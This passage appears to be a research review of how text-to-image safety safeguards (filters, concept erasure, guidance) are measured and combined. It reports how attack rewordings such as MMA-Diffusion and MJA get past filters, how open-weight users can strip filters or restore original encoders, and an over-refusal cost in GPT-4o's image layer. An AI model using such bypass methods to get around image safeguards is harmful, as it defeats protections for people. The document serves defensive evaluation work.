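This flexibility makes the wording part of the measurement. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *UnsafeBench*, tried three instructions with GPT-4V. Its F1 score was 0.61 when they simply asked whether an image was safe, 0.68 when they added definitions, and 0.71 when they also told it to ignore its own definition. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful images that the judge flags:

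F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

### UnsafeBench: eight judges and eleven harms

Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords to collect real images from the LAION-5B collection and AI-generated ones from the gallery Lexica. Three of the researchers labelled the images. Discarding unclear ones left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images. The table shows F1 scores for five of the eight judges on the AI-generated images. A dash means the judge is not designed for that harm.

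| F1, AI-generated images | Q16 | Multi-headed | NudeNet | LLaVA | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | – | 0.815 | 0.596 | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Shocking | 0.836 | 0.780 | – | 0.826 | 0.875 |
| Violence | 0.612 | 0.533 | – | 0.632 | 0.712 |
| Political | 0.597 | 0.744 | – | 0.340 | 0.909 |
| Illegal activity | 0.497 | – | – | 0.534 | 0.701 |
| Self-harm | 0.521 | – | – | 0.663 | 0.613 |
| Health | 0.615 | – | – | 0.665 | 0.621 |
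| Harassment | 0.416 | – | – | 0.224 | 0.635 |
| Deception | 0.384 | – | – | 0.179 | 0.422 |
| Hate | 0.336 | 0.225 | – | 0.169 | 0.254 |
| Spam | – | – | – | 0.045 | 0.171 |

Sexual and shocking images were the easiest to classify, and hateful images were among the hardest. No classifier had an F1 score above 0.34 on AI-generated hateful images, although Q16 reached 0.641 on real ones. F1 also falls when a test set contains few harmful images, which explains part of these differences and makes comparisons between rows only approximate. NudeNet's low score is for the version that classifies whole images, while many safeguard studies use the version that detects body parts. Current vision-language models are probably better than the GPT-4V tested here, but Q16, NudeNet and the multi-headed classifier are still common in safeguard research.

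Human labels are not perfectly consistent either. Qu and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their 2024 preprint gave 0.47 for the same number of images, and the published version doesn't explain the change.

Judges' errors can hide a real improvement. If a judge has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of harmless pictures, then

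measured rate = f + (r − f) · true rate

Qu and colleagues found that Q16 flagged 69.4% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of safe ones, while GPT-4V flagged 85.6% and 42.5%. Suppose a safeguard cuts the true rate of hateful images from 20% to 5%. The measured rate would fall from 27% to 19% with Q16 and from 51% to 45% with GPT-4V, so the safeguard would look weak with Q16 and almost useless with GPT-4V. The false-alarm rates may be lower in ordinary use, because Qu and colleagues found even their safe images by searching for harmful keywords.

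A safeguard can also change the classifier's errors. In the preprint, Qu and colleagues took photographs that NudeNet, Q16 or a third classifier had correctly flagged and turned them into oil paintings. Detection generally got worse as the painted style became stronger. A safeguard that made pictures look more like paintings could therefore lower its measured rate of harmful images without removing any harmful content.

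A single classifier can judge many kinds of harm about as well as separate classifiers can. Qu and colleagues trained eleven small classifiers, one per category, and also fine-tuned a single LLaVA model on all eleven categories. On their own test images, the separate classifiers had an F1 score of 0.859 and the single model had 0.844. On five outside datasets, the single model averaged higher, at 0.81 against 0.70. (These averages were calculated from the individual scores in the preprint, which gives the averages as 0.836 and 0.752.) LLaVA is much larger than the small classifiers, so this does not show that joint training is better in general.

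### A judge that knows what to look for

For T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues listed the harmful elements that each prompt was supposed to produce, such as visible blood or a particular company's logo. They then used a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to check whether the picture contained them.

The model classified 71.0% of the test images correctly with general category definitions and 91.8% with the specific descriptions. The biggest gain was for illegal trade, where accuracy rose from 2.4% to 86.0%. The specific descriptions include visible details, such as "cash hidden in a newspaper", that a general definition of illegal trade lacks.

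However, the test images were all risky, so the 91.8% is recall, and a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their judge flags harmless images. That rate matters a great deal when testing defences, because a good defence produces mostly harmless images. The larger 7B version of the model scored only 76.5% with the specific descriptions, so the small one may just answer "yes" more readily.

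A judge asked only about the requested content can also miss a different harm. If a defence replaces a corpse with a drug deal, the judge should find no corpse, and the picture counts as safe. This is a reasonable test of whether a defence suppresses what the user asked for, but less so of a general-purpose safeguard, which should keep every picture safe.

Zhang and colleagues' definition of violence causes another problem because it covers any image of blood, including medical pictures. A safeguard would get credit for removing the blood from a surgical illustration, even if a medical student needed the picture.

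### How quality scores hide damage

Researchers usually check benign utility with everyday captions from COCO, a dataset of ordinary photographs. Few of these captions resemble harmful requests. Suppose 30 out of 3,000 captions describe boxing, surgery or something similar, and a safeguard ruins all 30 pictures, lowering their CLIP scores from 31 to 20. The overall average would fall only from 31 to 30.89, which most readers would dismiss as noise. FID has the same weakness because it compares whole collections of pictures. It also doesn't check whether a picture matches its prompt.

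These scores can also miss damage to images made from ordinary prompts. Yousaf and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of High Utility* that FID and CLIP scores do not detect mistakes in the number, colour and arrangement of objects. They tested safeguards on TIFA, which has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about the resulting pictures, and on GenEval, which checks single objects, pairs, colours and counts. AdvUnlearn and STEREO in the table are concept-erasure methods designed to withstand attack prompts.

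| | CLIP score | FID | TIFA (%) | GenEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 26.5 | 17.23 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SAGE | 26.4 | 15.93 | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| RECE | 26.0 | 17.51 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| SLD | 25.5 | 21.85 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| DES | 25.5 | 16.23 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| STEREO | 24.6 | 21.69 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.9 | 20.67 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| MACE | 23.8 | 24.87 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 22.4 | 32.31 | 60.7 | 39.5 |
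| Safe-CLIP | 22.3 | 33.40 | 60.1 | 39.1 |

There is a strong case against FID. It does not reflect the damage from DES, and AdvUnlearn scores better than SLD on FID despite doing far worse on TIFA.

The case against the CLIP score is weaker than the paper suggests. Apart from a tie between SLD and DES, it ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA. The bigger problem is that small differences in CLIP score look unimportant. DES lost one point of CLIP score but 4.7 points on TIFA.

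Yousaf and colleagues also found that DES's CLIP score was about the same for every type of prompt, even though its TIFA score fell far more for food than for most other types. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because they compared the level of the CLIP score with the change in TIFA. Comparing the change in both would be fairer.

MACE's results also suggest that some of its low harmful rates come from pictures that fail to show what the prompt asked for. It succeeded on 8.8% of GenEval prompts that ask for two objects, compared with 34.9% for the unmodified model. A model that rarely draws two requested objects together will probably also fail to draw a person threatening someone with a knife.

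TIFA and GenEval are imperfect evidence. A vision-language model answers the TIFA questions, so its mistakes affect the scores. The prompts in both benchmarks are general, so they do not measure how a safeguard treats boxing matches or medical emergencies.

### Testing harmless prompts that look harmful

*OVERT* (2025) is a benchmark aimed at this gap, with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, spread over nine categories. The harmless prompts were generated automatically to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the results can show which of two services is more overcautious on the same prompts, but not how often ordinary users meet such refusals.

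Safety guidance, soft prompts and concept erasure usually return an image, so they could get a perfect score on a test that only counts refusals even if they altered harmless content, such as by replacing a boxing match with a handshake. This is a realistic concern, since Park and colleagues found that removing an unsafe subspace from the text vectors altered safety-adjacent terms more than other harmless ones. A better test would combine prompts like OVERT's with questions like TIFA's, such as "Are two people boxing?" or "Is the surgeon holding a scalpel?"

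### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of category-specific and general-purpose safeguards should use the same classifier to evaluate both on any given harm. The classifier can differ between harms, since a nudity detector is useless for identifying hateful images. No classifier used in the comparison should be one that either developer used to train or tune their safeguard.

People should then check a random sample of pictures from each safeguard, without knowing which safeguard produced each picture. Researchers could use these checks to estimate r and f separately for each safeguard and correct the measured rates. The samples need to be fairly large, because with 200 pictures per safeguard, a difference between true rates of 10% and 5% is only about twice its standard error and would be barely detectable.

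Each harm also needs its own safety-adjacent prompts: swimwear and classical sculpture for sexual content, combat sports and surgery for violence, and editorial cartoons for politics. Most safeguards have a setting that balances protection against image quality, so researchers should adjust both types of safeguard until they spoil the same share of these pictures before comparing rates of harmful images. Otherwise, one type may appear to work better only because its setting is more aggressive.

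The amount of training should also be equal, so if seven category-specific adapters each get 2,000 training steps, the general-purpose adapter should get 14,000 steps on the same combined data. Its size is harder to match, because seven rank-4 adapters have as many trainable parameters as one rank-28 adapter, but merging them as AlignGuard does leaves a single rank-4 adapter. Testing the general-purpose adapter at both ranks would show whether capacity matters. Tuning effort should be similar too. Yuan and colleagues tried seven loss weights for each of PromptGuard's four categories, or 28 combinations, so a single soft prompt trained on all four harms should get a similar number of attempts.

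## What happens when safeguards are combined

A developer can combine a general-purpose safeguard with a set of category-specific ones. The three main ways to combine safeguards fail in different ways.

- **Filters in parallel.** Several filters check the same request or picture, and the system blocks it if any of them flags it. Each extra filter can catch more harm, but it also adds false alarms.
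- **Defences at different stages.** An edited text encoder, for example, can feed an edited image network, with an image filter at the end. Later stages can catch what earlier ones missed, but they also have to work with whatever the earlier ones changed.
- **Routing.** The system chooses a category-specific safeguard for each prompt or denoising step. Safeguards that are switched off can't interfere, but a wrong choice may leave little protection.

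The keyword experiment by Xiang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how accurate routing has to be. On sexual prompts, SLD had a harmful rate of 3.2% with the sexual keywords, 59.4% with the violence keywords and 48.8% with all the keywords merged. If a router picks the sexual keywords with probability p and the violence keywords otherwise, then

harmful rate = 3.2p + 59.4(1 − p)

This is below 48.8% whenever p is above 0.19, so even a poor router would beat the merged list. The merged list worked much better on violent prompts. To beat it there, a router whose only mistake was choosing the sexual keywords would have to be right about 63% of the time.

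### Four filters on the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested parallel filters on T2I-RiskyPrompt, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. A keyword list and the classifier NSFW-T check the prompt. NSFW-I, which mainly detects pornography, and Q16 check the image.

| Harmful rate (%) | No filter | Keywords | NSFW-T | NSFW-I | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 17.2 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
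| Weapons and conflict | 84.6 | 22.2 | 11.0 | 81.6 | 36.5 | 18.1 |
| Other illegal content | 64.1 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 62.8 | 46.3 | 11.3 |
| Logos | 73.7 | 2.3 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 2.3 |
| Political figures | 91.4 | 17.8 | 30.7 | 91.2 | 75.7 | 17.7 |
| Average of all 14 subcategories | 79.0 | 11.9 | 24.7 | 66.2 | 51.0 | 8.9 |

(The paper prints an average of 17.0% for NSFW-T, but its fourteen entries average 24.7%.)

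The keyword list accounted for most of the reduction. Adding the other three filters lowered the average only from 11.9% to 8.9%. They made no difference for logos, because none of them is designed to detect copyright or trademark problems.

The results for political figures show how to check whether filters miss the same prompts. Among the prompts that produced a harmful picture without a filter, the keyword list let through 17.8/91.4, or 19.5%. The corresponding shares were 33.6% for NSFW-T, 99.8% for NSFW-I and 82.8% for Q16. If these misses were independent, the four filters together would give

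91.4% × 0.195 × 0.336 × 0.998 × 0.828 ≈ 5%

The measured rate was 17.7%, almost the same as with keywords alone. NSFW-T stopped about two-thirds of the harmful cases by itself, so the keyword list must also have stopped nearly all of those. For "other illegal content", the same calculation predicts 8.6%, and the measured rate was 11.3%. In that category, the two prompt filters each let through 27.9% but missed largely different prompts.

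However, other results in the same paper conflict with the numbers for political figures. The supplement gives the keyword list a detection rate of 99.8% on these prompts, so almost none should get far enough to produce an image. In a separate run with 50 prompts per subcategory, the four filters let through no political figures. If the true rate were 17.7%, the chance of that would be about one in 17,000. The main results for weapons are also odd, because the four filters together did worse than NSFW-T alone. That can't happen if the system blocks whatever any filter flags, so either one of the numbers is wrong or the filters were combined by some other rule, which the paper doesn't describe. The independence calculation is a sound test, but these numbers are weak evidence that the filters tend to miss the same cases involving politicians.

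The test also overstates how well the keyword list works, because Zhang and colleagues built the list from the benchmark's own prompts. For most subcategories, they had GPT-4o extract keywords and kept the most frequent ones. For politicians, logos and cartoon characters, they included every name that appeared. A new set of prompts would contain names and phrases that are missing from the list.

### False alarms and deliberate attacks

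Zhang and colleagues ran the filters only on risky prompts, so they did not measure false alarms. The keyword list would probably cause many, because it includes common words such as "bag", "power", "dark", "ants" and "physical". A request for a cashier at a grocery store's cash register would match three entries on the list.

If four filters each wrongly blocked 5% of harmless requests, the combination would wrongly block between 5% and 20% of them, depending on how much the filters' mistakes overlapped. If the mistakes were independent, it would block 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Filters therefore combine best when they miss different harmful prompts but wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

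The case for combining filters is stronger when users try to get around them. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 700 of the prompts with several attack methods. The table shows the average harmful rate for two of these methods: MMA-Diffusion, which replaces risky words with invented ones, and MJA, which rewrites the request in metaphors.

| Harmful rate (%) | Keywords | NSFW-T | NSFW-I | Q16 | All four |
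|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 2 | 19 | 67 | 47 | 0 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 64 | 23 | 76 | 58 | 5 |
| MJA | 41 | 52 | 79 | 54 | 25 |

MMA-Diffusion defeated the keyword list but barely affected NSFW-T, which responds to the meaning of the whole prompt. All four filters together held the rate to 5%. MJA weakened both prompt filters, and a quarter of its prompts got past the combination. For explicit pornography, 48% got past, although the four filters had let nothing through in the main test. A combination that seems to block all ordinary prompts can still let many reworded ones through if one kind of rewording defeats most of its filters.

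### Editing the text encoder and the image network

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, combined safeguards at two different stages inside the model. Their own method, HiRM, retrains the text encoder. It changes only the encoder's first block of layers but measures success at the last one, where the meaning of the whole prompt comes together. In simplified form, the loss for a prompt with T tokens is

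L = (1/T) Σ ‖hₜ − rₜ‖²

where hₜ is the last block's vector for token t and rₜ is the target. One version, HiRM-R, uses random targets. The other, HiRM-S, uses meaningful ones. For nudity, it takes the vectors of a prompt about nudity and subtracts a nudity direction, which comes from comparing phrases such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment".

Lee and colleagues first added HiRM-R to three concept-erasure methods that retrain the image network of FLUX.1. They tested each combination on nudity, using prompts written to defeat safeguards. The "expected" columns give the rate we would see if the two defences worked independently.

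| Harmful rate (%) | Ring-A-Bell, alone | With HiRM-R | Expected | MMA-Diffusion, alone | With HiRM-R | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 88.4 | 37.9 | – | 25.4 | 9.7 | – |
| ESD | 41.1 | 12.6 | 17.6 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| CA | 11.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| EraseAnything | 29.5 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On Ring-A-Bell, all three combinations did better than expected if the safeguards acted independently, although for ESD and CA the difference was only a few prompts. On MMA-Diffusion, CA did slightly worse with HiRM-R added. The percentages suggest 1,000 prompts, so the 12 extra harmful pictures could be due to chance, but adding HiRM-R clearly didn't help. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell by at most 0.001.

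These results are encouraging because HiRM-R alone was a mediocre defence on FLUX.1. HiRM-R edits only the CLIP encoder, but FLUX.1 also encodes the prompt with T5. An edited image network can still suppress nudity conveyed by the T5 encoding.

The second experiment is closer to what a developer trying to prevent several harms would need. The researchers took an image network edited with SPEED to remove 50 celebrities and joined it to a text encoder trained with HiRM-S to suppress nudity.

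| | SPEED alone | HiRM-S alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate, Ring-A-Bell (%) | – | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Harmful rate, MMA-Diffusion (%) | – | 3.30 | 1.70 |
| Recognition of erased celebrities (%) | 3.46 | – | 3.64 |
| Recognition of other celebrities (%) | 88.48 | – | 79.30 |
| CLIP score, ordinary captions | – | 0.306 | 0.304 |

With both protections in place, nudity stayed rare and the erased celebrities stayed erased. But the detector failed to recognise 20.7% of the celebrities who were meant to be kept, up from 11.5%. Lee and colleagues call this loss marginal, but it's large for a method whose main advantage is precision.

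A likely cause is that HiRM-S changes the text encoder that SPEED's edit depends on. SPEED's weight change Δ has no effect on a preserved name's original text vector c, because Δc = 0. HiRM-S turns c into a slightly different vector c′, and nothing guarantees that Δc′ = 0. HiRM-S could also have damaged the names by itself, since it trains without any set of concepts to preserve. The published results don't include HiRM-S alone on the celebrity test, so they don't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, rerunning SPEED with the new encoder's vectors should repair much of the damage and would take only seconds.

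### Stacking guidance methods

Park and colleagues, who developed CALM, also tested pairs of safeguards that need no training, adding either SafeD or SGF to either SLD or SAFREE. SafeD and SGF both use reference images to correct the picture during denoising. SLD also acts during denoising, while SAFREE mainly edits the text vectors. These tests, too, concern nudity and use prompts written to defeat safeguards.

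| | Harmful rate, Ring-A-Bell (%) | Harmful rate, UnlearnDiffAtk (%) | Harmful rate, MMA-Diffusion (%) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 79.7 | 80.2 | 96.2 | 24.53 | 0.312 |
| SLD | 64.6 | 69.0 | 93.6 | 28.93 | 0.306 |
| SLD and SafeD | 43.0 | 52.6 | 73.5 | 26.91 | 0.297 |
| SLD and SGF | 16.5 | 20.7 | 42.5 | 36.41 | 0.291 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 28.4 | 60.3 | 26.44 | 0.308 |
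| SAFREE and SafeD | 15.2 | 21.6 | 48.4 | 23.83 | 0.299 |
| SAFREE and SGF | 7.6 | 25.9 | 58.1 | 26.85 | 0.300 |

Adding SGF to SLD cut the harmful rate on Ring-A-Bell from 64.6% to 16.5%, but FID rose from 28.93 to 36.41. Adding SGF to SAFREE barely changed FID. This fits the idea that two corrections at the same stage distort pictures more than corrections at different stages. However, adding SafeD to SLD improved FID, even though SafeD also acts during denoising. All four combinations lowered the CLIP score, which means their pictures matched ordinary prompts slightly less well.

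The best pair doesn't always contain the best single safeguard. SAFREE alone was far stronger than SLD alone on all three sets, but with SGF added, SLD did better than SAFREE on UnlearnDiffAtk and MMA-Diffusion. On MMA-Diffusion, SGF removed more than half of the harmful cases that SLD left but only about 4% of those that SAFREE left. Presumably SGF and SAFREE tend to fail on the same MMA-Diffusion prompts.

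Park and colleagues did not run SafeD or SGF alone, which limits what these results can prove. If SGF alone had a harmful rate near 16.5% on Ring-A-Bell, adding SLD would barely reduce harmful images but would still cause some of the damage to ordinary pictures.

### Layers in public services

As far as OpenAI has described them, its image services combine all of these ideas except edits aimed at single concepts. When OpenAI (2025) released image generation in GPT-4o, the first layer was the chat model, which could decline to call the image tool. If it did call the tool, classifiers could still block the request.

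The company found that the first layer, refusals by the chat model, raised the score for avoiding unsafe output from 0.955 to 0.971 but lowered the score for avoiding wrongful refusals from 0.941 to 0.856. If these scores are shares of test cases, unsafe results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, while wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. That is a large increase in wrongful refusals for a 1.6-point drop in unsafe results, though a company might accept it for the most serious harms.

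The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 breaks down the results by harm. The table shows GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst's results on prompts that OpenAI designed to elicit violations. The last column is the blocked share divided by the sum of the blocked and harmful shares.

| | Safe picture (%) | Blocked (%) | Harmful picture shown (%) | Share of unsafe cases blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 99.4 |
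| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 96 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 95 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 96 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 78 |
| All categories | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 95 |

The system blocks nearly nine in ten sexual requests, but most prompts about other harms produce a picture that OpenAI considers safe. Either the sexual prompts in the test were more explicit, or the layers are stricter about sex. The system does worst on wrongdoing, which covers violent and nonviolent crime, perhaps because such scenes often combine ordinary things.

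These differences are based on few pictures. Judging by the percentages, 0.52% is one picture out of about 193, and 2.86% is seven out of about 245. The last column may also overstate how well the system works, because a request it refused at the start might have produced a harmless picture.

The card doesn't show which layer stopped what. The same safety reasoning model checks both the inputs and the finished picture. The picture gives it new information, but it may misapply a policy in the same way in both checks. Testing the system with each layer switched off in turn would show how much each one adds.

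The monitor is general-purpose, but OpenAI adds category-specific measures. It gives the monitor a separate written policy for images that could help someone create a biological threat, and it runs extra evaluations for risks to minors. Its safety site also lists a model card for a dedicated classifier of child sexual abuse images. After generation, automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of biological misuse, and the company can suspend accounts. This review can catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many requests that each look innocent.

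The evaluation in the 2.5 card contains no harmless prompts, so it doesn't update the 2025 figure for wrongful refusals. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools, so a new layer that wrongly blocked one harmless request in a thousand would stop roughly 4 million a week.

### What remains when the weights are public

A company that publishes its model loses control of most of these layers.

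| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Prompt filter or image filter | Users can leave it out |
| Safety guidance | Users can leave it out |
| Soft prompt or separate adapter | Users can leave it out |
| Edited text encoder | Stays in the published model, but users may be able to swap in the original |
| Edited image network | Stays unless someone retrains it or has the unedited weights |
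| Filtered training data | Its effect stays, but further training can weaken it |

Users can undo an edit to a text encoder if the original encoder is public. In HiRM, Lee and colleagues protected FLUX.1 by replacing its CLIP encoder with an edited one, with no further training. A user can put the public original back just as easily. Edits to the image network of an old model like Stable Diffusion 1.4 have the same weakness, because many people already have the unedited version on their computers. An edit protects much better if the developer makes it before the first release.

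Even combined safeguards have limits. *OPSD-Erase*, which retrains the image network on the states it passes through while generating pictures, assumes an attacker who can write any prompt but doesn't change the weights. It excludes attackers who retrain the model because they can, in principle, bring erased concepts back. That assumption is reasonable for casual users but not for communities that routinely fine-tune models. The paper cites a study of 40.6 million images on Civitai, a site for sharing open models and their output, in which the share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

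For an open model, only combinations built into the weights are useful. Adding SGF to SLD helps a company that runs its own service but not one that publishes the model. Combining HiRM with SPEED, or merging adapters into the weights as AlignGuard does, can help both kinds of company.

### What makes defences complementary

The most direct measure of whether safeguard B is worth adding to safeguard A is the share of A's misses that B removes:

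added protection = (rate with A − rate with A and B) / rate with A

This was 59% when Zhang and colleagues added three filters to the keyword list for "other illegal content", and 92% under the MMA-Diffusion attack. It was 69% when Lee and colleagues added HiRM-R to ESD on Ring-A-Bell. For political figures, the extra filters added less than 1%, if the main table is right.

Combining safeguards that work at different stages helps because the later one has different information. An image filter can catch a harmful picture that came from an innocent prompt, and an edited image network can suppress a concept that the encoder failed to block. But stage only roughly predicts whether two safeguards will fail together. Safeguards at different stages can miss the same harmful content if they were trained on similar data or use the same mistaken definition of harm. The keyword list and NSFW-T both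 check the prompt, yet they failed under different attacks.

Whether safeguards interfere with each other also depends on how they intervene. Filters can't undo each other's work, because anything one filter blocks stays blocked. When guidance methods are combined, their corrections to the noise prediction may cancel out. Soft prompts occupy separate positions in the prompt, which may be why PromptGuard's four soft prompts combined with little interference. Edits at successive stages don't cancel out, but the second edit has to work with the output of the first, so a developer who changes the encoder should recalculate or retest everything after it.

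Adding a safeguard should also work better than simply making the existing one stricter. CALM alone had a lower harmful rate than SLD with SGF on all three attack sets and barely changed FID, although SLD with SGF did much better than SLD alone. Few studies compare a combination with a stricter single safeguard that affects harmless pictures equally.
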